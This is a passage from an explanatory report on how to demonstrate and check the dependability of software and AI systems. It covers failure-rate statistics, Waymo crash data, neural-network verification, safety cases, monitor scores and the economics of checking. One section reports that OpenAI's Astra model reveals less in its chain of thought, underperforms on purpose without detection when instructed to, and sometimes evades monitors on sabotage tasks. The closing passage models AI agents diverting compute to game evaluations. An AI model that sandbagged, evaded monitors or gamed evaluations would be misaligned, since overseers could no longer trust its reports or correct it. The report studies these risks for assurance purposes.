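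In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument and found it still valid. Requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while that of a newly proposed reactor needed 10⁻⁹. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but it was uncertain whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that judged the answers was right. They also rejected a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others had attributed to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. The payments agent could process 3 million old invoices in a few days if the company ran enough copies, but someone would still have to know the right answer for each one.

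### Starting from what an assessor already believes

Road vehicles have a less extreme target. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/p rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. If fatalities occur and the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate, it would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer.

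These figures ignore everything known about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when there are no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts they can't justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. In Zhao and colleagues' example, she makes two statements about the fatality rate. She is 90% confident that it meets the developer's goal of being at least 100 times lower than the human rate, and certain that it is no lower than one in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines can fail even on a perfectly driven car. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that leaves her with the least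 confidence after the test.

In their main theorem, this worst prior puts the whole 90% on a single rate that meets the goal and the remaining 10% on a single rate that misses it. If the fleet has had no fatalities, the second rate lies just beyond the limit the assessor wants to claim, because a fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers can go a long way without killing anyone and is therefore the hardest kind of bad fleet to rule out.

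With these beliefs, the assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If she starts out only 10% confident that they meet the goal, she needs 476 million, well above the RAND figure.

Driving 69 million miles without a fatality is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing the same. It only cuts the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%, and she held most of her confidence before the test began. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs this strong for the safety levels people want.

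The result is also very sensitive to failures. With one fatality, the theorem's formula gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. Under the worst prior, a fleet that meets its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the fleet doesn't meet its goal.

### What Waymo's mileage can support

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver and publishes their mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates. Waymo (2026) reports over 220 million driverless miles in five areas through March 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

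A percentage alone doesn't show how many crashes it is based on. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 45 fewer crashes for this category, along with the differences for the other two. The table works backwards from these figures to estimate the crash counts. Its intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

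| Crashes over 220 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reductions have been fairly stable. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92%, 83% and 82% for the same three categories. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), citing Electrek, describes a September update that covers 271 million miles and puts the number of injury crashes avoided at 841. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the latest figure for serious crashes, a 95% reduction. An earlier study at 56.7 million miles broke the results down by type, and Waymo lists 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and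 82% fewer with cyclists.

All of these comparisons are the company's own, although some have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made a separate comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The injury-crash figure almost matches Waymo's own. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

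Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* argues that 89 Waymo crashes, only 64 of them in driverless operation, can't meaningfully be compared with 24 million human ones. The imbalance isn't a problem in itself. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, Waymo would have had about 200 driverless crashes, too many for chance to explain the difference from 64. Allowing for chance variation in the 64, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. The article's other objection is stronger. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never report, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes.

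Differences in where and how people drive are harder to remove. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8% for human drivers. Crashes on slower streets are milder. Analysts also point out that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

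Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to support the claim that they have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the areas they serve. The mileage probably supports the same claim for serious injuries, since even the low end of the interval is an 82% reduction. However, three crashes is a small number, and the mix of streets could explain part of the gap.

Waymo's 271 million miles don't yet support a claim about deaths. Human drivers would cause about three fatalities over that distance at the national rate, but even with no deaths, it falls just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With one fatality, the classical requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The requirement is higher still if human drivers kill fewer people per mile on the slow streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's headline category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show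 the death rate separately. The mileage is also weak evidence about other companies' cars, or about Waymo's cars on roads they haven't driven.

### What breaks the calculation

The 3/p rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that no trial affects another. Daniels and Tudor argue that software rarely meets these conditions. Their clearest example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it works for 35,040 hours and then fails. Just before the failure, the rule would have supported a claim that the program fails less than once in 10,000 hours.

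They conclude that engineers shouldn't assign failure rates to software in this way at all. That seems too strong, given Littlewood and Strigini's point that nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. But the example shows that more hours of testing can't replace more varied conditions, because a thousand copies running for the same four years would have missed the same bug.

Correlation between tests has a similar effect. If the payments agent's invoices come in batches of 100 near-identical bills, and it gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, then 3 million decisions amount to only 30,000 independent trials and support a claim of one error in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

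An assessor often only suspects that test results are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover this doubt and found that, beyond some point, further failure-free tests can lower confidence. A very good but imperfect system should eventually fail at least once. If it never does, the assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the test cases are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. A few scattered failures can then leave her more confident than none would, because they show that the tests can detect them.

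Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system is simple enough that it might contain no faults, but it still has an upper limit. An assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is faultless, and who has a 5% suspicion that its failures cluster, can never get much beyond 93% confidence through failure-free tests alone.

Software updates cause more trouble in practice because, strictly, any change to the program restarts the count. If the company replaces the model behind its payments agent every 90 days, no version makes more than 900,000 decisions, and testing can support a claim of about 3.3 errors in a million at best. Waymo's 271 million miles also come from many versions of its software.

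An assessor can reuse some of the evidence from an old version if she has reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much. Suppose a car's previous version drove the 69 million fatality-free miles from the earlier example. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles. If she is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because her strong belief about meeting the goal was about the old version, and it carries over only if the new version is no worse, which she believes less strongly. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

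Finally, the rule uses a count of the failures that someone has noticed. If the company detects only half of its agent's errors, 3 million apparently clean decisions support a claimed error rate of two in a million instead of one in a million. If it detects only one error in 50, the supported rate rises to one in 20,000. Overpaid suppliers may well keep quiet, so a record without complaints could be closer to the second case.

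### Measuring calibration when errors are rare

Companies could use an agent's stated confidence to decide which decisions to check, but that confidence needs testing too. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that this testing gets harder as agents improve. To estimate calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, an auditor needs enough errors to tell whether they occur as often as the agent's confidence implies.

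Wang derives a floor for the auditor's uncertainty proportional to (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the error rate, m is the number of decisions with known right answers, and L limits how sharply the calibration gap can change between similar confidence levels. With L at 1, an error rate of 0.2% and 10,000 labelled decisions, the floor is about 0.6 percentage points, three times the error rate. The company would need 250,000 labelled decisions to lower it to 0.2 points. Merely detecting a calibration error as large as the error rate takes on the order of 1/ε decisions, or 500, because with fewer the auditor may not see a single error. The 3/p rule gives 1,500 for much the same reason.

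The paper's slogan, that better models are harder to audit, is true only in relative terms. For an agent with a 16% error rate, the floor with the same 10,000 decisions would be 2.5 points, which is worse than 0.6 in absolute terms but only a sixth of that agent's error rate. Auditing gets harder only if people demand more precision as the error rate falls, as they may well do when each remaining error is serious.

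This is a single-author preprint, and its bounds describe the worst case, so real agents may have calibration gaps that are much easier to measure. The central formula fits the earlier work it builds on, at least as Wang describes that work. Sun and colleagues (2023) and Futami and Fujisawa (2024) found methods whose error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, the same rate as in Wang's formula. Wang adds the role of the error rate and a proof that no method can do better, which leaves a small (logarithmic) gap between the best known method and the proven limit. The proof adapts a technique that Lepski and colleagues published in 1999.

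Some of the paper's applications are less convincing. Wang reports that when three models are ranked on each subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, 65% of the rankings are noise. But he compares differences in accuracy with the floor for calibration, which is much higher than the margin for accuracy. On the professional law questions, the models' accuracies differ by 4 points, which is below the calibration floor of 17.5 points but above the margin of about 2.3 points given by the paper's own formula for accuracy.

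The floor is still a useful warning about small tests. With L at 1, it would be about 0.14 for GPT-5.5's 78 airline runs in the Princeton results. That is almost as large as the difference between GPT-5.5's calibration score and GPT-5.2's, which is 0.16 lower.

The uncertainty is smaller if the auditor can choose which decisions to label. Wang shows that it then shrinks with √(ε/m). For the payments agent and 10,000 decisions, that is roughly 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.6, ignoring constant factors. But choosing doesn't help if nobody knows the right answers. A well-calibrated agent and a badly calibrated one can make the same decisions with the same stated confidence, so an auditor who sees only those outputs can't tell them apart.

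## How can a system's decisions be checked, and how is checkability measured?

The calculations in the previous section assume that someone can tell a right decision from a wrong one. For the payments agent, a short program can compare the account number on every payment with the supplier register, but no program can establish from the same records that an invoice is genuine. Each of the methods below can check some properties but not others.

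### Checking outputs against a specification

A specification is a precise statement of what counts as a correct result. For the payments agent, it might require that the agent never pays an invoice twice and that every payment equals the invoice total. Testers run the system on chosen cases and report the share that pass, and often also the share of the program's code that the tests executed. Jackson points out in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that a passed test is no evidence about a slightly different input, because software can behave quite differently on two similar inputs. He cites a study in which an automatic test generator reached only 36% of the branches in one component.

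A proof can show that a system meets its specification for every input. An engineer writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. The result is a yes or no, along with a list of assumptions, such as that the compiler translates the code correctly.

Both methods depend on the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a machine-checked proof would confirm this. Tests can also reject correct programs, as some SWE-bench Verified tests did.

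The tools that produce proofs can contain bugs too. In SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify other software, one safeguard is the "verification witness", a record of the grounds for a verdict. Separate programs check these records, so someone who doubts a verifier can rely on a second, independent tool. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers both the verifiers and these checkers.

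### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no readable rules to compare with a specification, so researchers often prove the narrower claim that no small change to a particular input changes the decision. Let x be an input, such as an image, and ε the largest allowed change to each of its numbers. The claim is that every input x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i gets the same decision as x. Nobody can try all of these inputs, so a verifier calculates limits on what the network can output for any of them.

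In a tiny example network, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is the sum of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The decision changes if the output exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the output between 0 and 2, which doesn't settle whether the decision can change. If a verifier splits the input range at zero, one of the neurons is always 0 in each half, so the output is at most 1 and the decision provably can't change. But every neuron split in this way can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰. Good verifiers calculate tighter limits first and split far less often.

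*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven such tools performed on cases that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample or fail to settle it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the main track, or 95%, proving the property in 55% of cases and refuting it in 40%. The table shows its results on six sets of cases, the last two from a secondary track. The organisers scheduled a seventh competition for July 2026.

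| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Image classification (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
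| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Results on the collision-avoidance networks show how much verification tools have improved. Early attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days per case, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The winner's 95% share is partly due to safeNLP's tiny networks, which account for 40% of the main-track cases. Without them, its share is 92%. Some designers also removed easy cases, so these percentages do not estimate how many of a typical network's decisions could be verified.

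A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of its cases allowed changes to only a single pixel. The winner settled just 62.5% of cases for the vision transformers, which designers had deliberately made small and which use the same type of architecture as language models. Large language models have billions of parameters. safeNLP uses a language model to turn each sentence into numbers, but the proof covers only the small classifier that receives those numbers.

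A proof that tiny changes in colour never alter a decision also doesn't show that the decision is right. It is equally valid for a wrong decision, and the two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The competition also gives some evidence about whether a claimed proof can be trusted. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 cases had both a claimed proof and a counterexample. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The organisers found that rounding differences between computers can make a counterexample valid on one machine and invalid on another. Under their strict rule for accepting counterexamples, NNV came first on these cases. With a tolerance of one in a million, 19 of its proofs counted as errors and its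 score fell to zero.

Another set, SoundnessBench, contains 50 properties, all false by design, yet one tool reported proving 12 of them and another 18. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50, but its own team designed the set. Kaulen and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to output proofs that others can check, much as SV-COMP uses witnesses.

### Taking over when a limit is crossed

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the running system against a stated limit, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system crosses it. This method doesn't require a proof about the complex system.

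Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down. The backup controller must therefore take over at least 50 metres from the obstacle. Engineers can prove that the car will then stop in time, whatever the driving software decides, as long as the sensors work and the road allows that much braking.

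The useful information is the limit, the assumptions behind the proof, and how often the backup takes over too late or unnecessarily. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 metres would leave more room to stop on a wet road but cause more needless braking.

A wrong assumption can defeat even a perfectly programmed safeguard. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent the use of reverse thrust in the air, its software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, which the designers had treated as equivalent to being on the ground. The aircraft slid on the wet runway without turning its wheels and overran it with reverse thrust disabled, even though the program had met its specification.

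Runtime assurance also needs a safe fallback. The payments agent can hold a suspicious payment, but an aircraft's backup controller must be able to fly the aircraft. A limit also covers only the cases it describes, so a rule that holds every payment above $10,000 to a new supplier would still let a fraudulent $9,000 payment through.

### Test coverage in aviation

Aviation standards also specify how thoroughly developers must test their software. For the most critical programs, they require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

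Suppose the payments software pays an invoice if a manager has approved it (A) and either the supplier is known (B) or the amount is under $100 (C). The rule is "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough.

| Test | A: approved | B: known supplier | C: under $100 | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

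Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Running fewer tests can miss mistakes. If the programmer mistakenly made the software pay only when exactly one of B and C is true, it would still pass the same four tests with full coverage, but it would then reject every small invoice from a known supplier.

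Whether this coverage reduces failures is disputed. Jackson calls it extremely costly and writes that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. He was discussing DO-178B, which DO-178C has since replaced, but the newer edition kept the rule. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues more broadly that even an organisation with the best development process can produce seriously flawed software, so following a process isn't sufficient evidence that the product is dependable.

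MC/DC makes testers run combinations of conditions they might otherwise skip, and it can expose code that no requirement calls for. Aircraft software has a good record, but its developers also use reviews and many other tests, so it is unclear from the record how much MC/DC contributes. A direct comparison would need similar programs developed with and without it, and enough use of both to count very rare failures. Coverage is therefore reasonable evidence that testing was thorough, but there is little basis for converting it into a failure rate.

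Code coverage means even less for neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends mostly on its learned weights and a single input can run nearly all of its code. In guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead asks for "learning assurance". Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained network performs well on new data and stays stable under small changes. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more autonomous ones.

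Formal verification can supply some of the evidence needed to check a system's decisions. Collins Aerospace contributed neural networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts to VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 cases, and the property being checked was false in 23 of those cases.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the payments agent might claim that the agent loses less than $50,000 a year to fraud, and support this with test results, the limit on payments to new suppliers and records of how quickly staff respond to alarms.

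Jackson argues that an independent party should be able to audit such a case, and that its argument should be sound and leave no gaps for the auditor to fill by intuition. The National Research Council adds a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should take at most a tenth of the effort of building it. This is one of the few numerical measures proposed for checkability itself, but it measures only effort, so a short, well-organised case could meet it and still be wrong.

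Assessors also need to know how much confidence a case justifies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that standards generally give no guidance on this. They examine a seemingly cautious argument in which an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, so she treats the weaker claim of less than once in 1,000 as certain.

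The argument fails because the expert still has 1% doubt. If an expert has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, and nothing more is known, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy, because the system might fail every time if the expert is wrong. Here that is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about one in 100. To justify a failure probability of one in 1,000 this way, her doubt would have to be below 0.1%. Evidence of failure-free operation can lower this upper bound.

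The Sizewell B nuclear plant is a rare case in which such a judgement was later checked. The original requirement for its computer-based protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided backup. According to Bishop and colleagues, extensive testing after the plant was licensed supported the weaker figure with high confidence. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant, so it doesn't establish how often safety cases are right.

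AI companies are starting to consider safety cases too, and OpenAI proposed them for training runs in September 2026. A safety case made only before release would come too late to prevent harm that an agent causes during training. A month before the proposal, OpenAI had put its largest planned run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A safety case would have to specify what that evidence must show and how much of it is enough.

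The evidence may also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. A safety case based on the earlier evaluations would have had a gap that its reviewers probably couldn't see.

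### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour this way.

Testers measure checkability using tasks where they already know whether the model did something specific, such as using a forbidden shortcut. They count how often a monitor detects the behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. They can combine the two by multiplying the detection rate by the share of runs without the behaviour that the monitor clears. A monitor that detects the behaviour in 90% of the runs where it occurs and clears 80% of the other runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none.

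OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability is lower in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as substantial and present across most output lengths.

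When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from adversarial tests and that it found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count indicates better behaviour if the flags are equally sensitive for both models. But if the flags depend partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could occur because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

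A good monitorability score for one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI had earlier reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which it took as support for monitoring. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, which weakens that support. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending its "looped" architecture, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. They feared this could eventually make reasoning completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard.

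A high score applies only to the behaviours tested. A chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the decision, so one that shows no problems doesn't prove that the decision was sound.

### Proving which model produced an output

A customer who pays for decisions from a particular model usually can't see whether the provider used it or substituted a cheaper one. Cryptography can let the customer check. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each output, the provider then supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. The proof is called zero-knowledge because the customer can check it without seeing the weights.

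Checking a proof gives a yes or no, with a negligible chance that a false proof passes. Researchers mainly report the extra computing needed. In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) puts it at 110 to 190 times for each non-linear operation, a step in a network that goes beyond adding and multiplying.

The proof shows that the computation took place as stated, but not that the model is good or that its input was true. If Michigan's MiDAS system had supplied such proofs, every false fraud finding would still have come with a valid proof. The method is still useful alongside testing, because it can show that the version that made a decision is the one the testers examined.

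### What a measure of verifiability would need

These methods produce results in different units, so nobody can compare a 95% share of settled cases with a monitorability score of 0.72. A general measure would have to specify who is checking, what access they have, which property they check, how often they are wrong, and how much time or money each check takes. The example below shows what such a measure might look like for the payments agent, using invented figures.

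| Who checks | Property | Wrong payments missed | Right payments questioned | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with the supplier register | Account number is correct | 1% | 0.1% | 1 minute |
| Clerk who phones the supplier | Invoice is genuine | 10% | 2% | 15 minutes |
| Outside auditor with only the agent's log | Invoice is genuine | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | – |

All three rows describe the same payments agent, so a single verifiability score would leave out most of what its owner needs to know.

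VNN-COMP probably comes closest to this format because it states each property, fixes the time limit and hardware, and counts known wrong verdicts. However, its tools need access to the full network, and companies that rent an AI model over the internet usually don't have that access.

The miss rate, the share of errors that a check fails to catch, is the hardest figure to obtain because someone has to know the right answers independently of the check. SoundnessBench handles this by using properties that are false by design, and monitorability tests use misbehaviour already known to the testers. The company could add forged invoices to the clerks' work and count how many they catch. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The Astra results also suggest measuring the miss rate again with a system that is trying to avoid detection.

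## What does checking cost, and when is it worth paying for?

A check is worth paying for when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. That loss is the error rate, times the probability that the check detects an error, times the loss avoided by catching one. Suppose each wrong payment costs the company $500 and a $1 check detects 80% of errors. The payments agent's error rate is 0.2%, so a check saves 0.002 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.80 on average, and checking every payment would lose an average of 20 cents per check.

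The company can do better by checking only the riskiest payments. Suppose it can identify a tenth of its payments that contains 60% of the errors. The error rate among those payments is 1.2%, so each check saves $4.80 on average.

| Payments checked each day | Errors among them | Cost of checks | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 |
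| Riskiest 1,000 | 12 | $1,000 | $4,800 | +$3,800 |
| Other 9,000 | 8 | $9,000 | $3,200 | −$5,800 |

If the company never checks the other 9,000 payments, it won't notice errors becoming more common among them. Checking 100 of them at random each day would cost about $64 more than it saves and would find an error only about once every two weeks. The main reason to do it is to learn whether the risk estimates still hold. A fuller calculation would also include false alarms, which would add about 20 cents to the cost of each check if 1% of correct payments were wrongly stopped and each cost $20 to sort out.

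With these figures, checking a group of payments is worthwhile only if its error rate is above 0.25%, which is $1 ÷ (0.8 × $500). If the agent's error rate falls tenfold to 0.02%, a check on the riskiest tenth saves only 48 cents, so it is no longer worth its $1 cost.

Rare large losses can reverse this. Suppose one error in 100 sends $300,000 to a fraudster. The average loss per error rises from $500 to about $3,500, and a check on the riskiest tenth saves about $3.36 even with the improved agent, as long as it catches large errors as often as small ones. The decision can therefore depend on how often such losses happen, which the company can't measure well. Even if they happened in only one in a million payments, they would add 24 cents to the value of an average check, and by the 3/p rule the company would need 3 million payments without such a loss to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

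### When the person checking bears only some of the loss

The rule so far assumes that whoever does a check also gets the benefit. Often, though, a worker does the checking while the employer bears most of the loss from missed errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models such a worker. She can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates, she chooses how carefully to check the result, and she redoes the task if she finds an error.

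Let p be the AI system's chance of success, s the worker's checking effort, φ(s) her chance of detecting an error and V(s) the cost of that effort. Let q be her own chance of success, C what it costs her to do the task, and B the difference to her between success and failure. Checking a delegated task is then worth

(1 − p) × φ(s) × (Bq − C) − V(s).

This is the checking rule with one refinement. The first two terms are the error rate and the detection probability. The bracket is her gain from correcting an error, after allowing for the effort of redoing the task and the chance that she fails too. Each extra bit of effort improves detection less than the last, so she stops at some middle level, or doesn't check at all if even the first bit isn't worthwhile.

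The worker does best by delegating either all of her tasks or none, because her payoff rises or falls in direct proportion to the share she delegates. A tiny change in ability can therefore change how she does every task, if it changes whether delegating is worthwhile. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, in which the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Costs and payoffs are in arbitrary units.

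| Cost of doing a task herself | Skill at checking | What she does | Tasks done correctly | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.35 | All tasks herself | 75.0% | 7.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | Delegates all and checks | 74.3% | 7.05 |
| 1.39 | 0.10 | All tasks herself | 75.0% | 7.08 |
| 1.41 | 0.10 | Delegates all without checking | 65.0% | 4.90 |

In the first pair of rows, the worker becomes slightly better at checking, and the employer ends up worse off. She is now just good enough at checking that delegating to the AI system saves her effort, but she catches only about 35% of its errors. In the second pair, a task becomes slightly more tiring and the success rate drops by ten points.

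A better AI system can also reduce the share of tasks done correctly. If its success rate rose from 65% to 70%, workers with poor checking skills would start delegating once a task cost them 0.7 instead of 1.4. Workers whose costs fall between 0.7 and 1.4 would then get 70% of tasks right, down from 75%.

In Huang and colleagues' main model, the change from delegating without checks to delegating with them is gradual, because checking effort rises from zero as skill improves. The change is abrupt when a worker stops doing the tasks herself, but it becomes smoother if each further task is harder to delegate than the last. The paper nevertheless describes the boundaries between all three ways of working as sharp. An employer who can observe checking can pay for it directly, which makes more workers willing to do it.

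Nobody in this model is careless or biased, so it offers an explanation for weak oversight that doesn't depend on declining attention. The evidence for it is limited, however. Huang and colleagues fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched those of experts. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI system, which got 14 right by itself. With the system, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. These results are consistent with a worker who gives up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration.

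### Do markets buy too little checking?

A company faces the same problem when its errors harm other people. Suppose it bears only a tenth of each $500 loss and its suppliers bear the rest. Checking the riskiest payments still prevents $4.80 of losses per check, but the company saves only 48 cents, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 on each check. It would stop checking once its share of the loss fell below about 21%.

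Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this could happen across the economy. In their model, companies automate a task when an AI system can do it for less than a person's wage, and check the work when that costs less than they have budgeted for checking. The cost of checking is the checker's wage times the delay before a mistake becomes visible, divided by the available stock of human experience. More computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't make people faster at checking. It may make checking more expensive, because juniors who no longer do routine work don't gain the experience needed to check well.

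As a result, a growing number of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies budget for checking according to how much of the harm they would have to pay for. As that share approaches zero, so does the budget, and deploying without checks becomes rational for each company even when society loses from it. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour liability rules and compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay for more of the harm.

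In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that firms' owners don't necessarily buy too little verification of their AI agents and may even buy too much. In the model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task such as gaming an evaluation. Owners can make diversion less rewarding by paying for verification, such as hidden tests.

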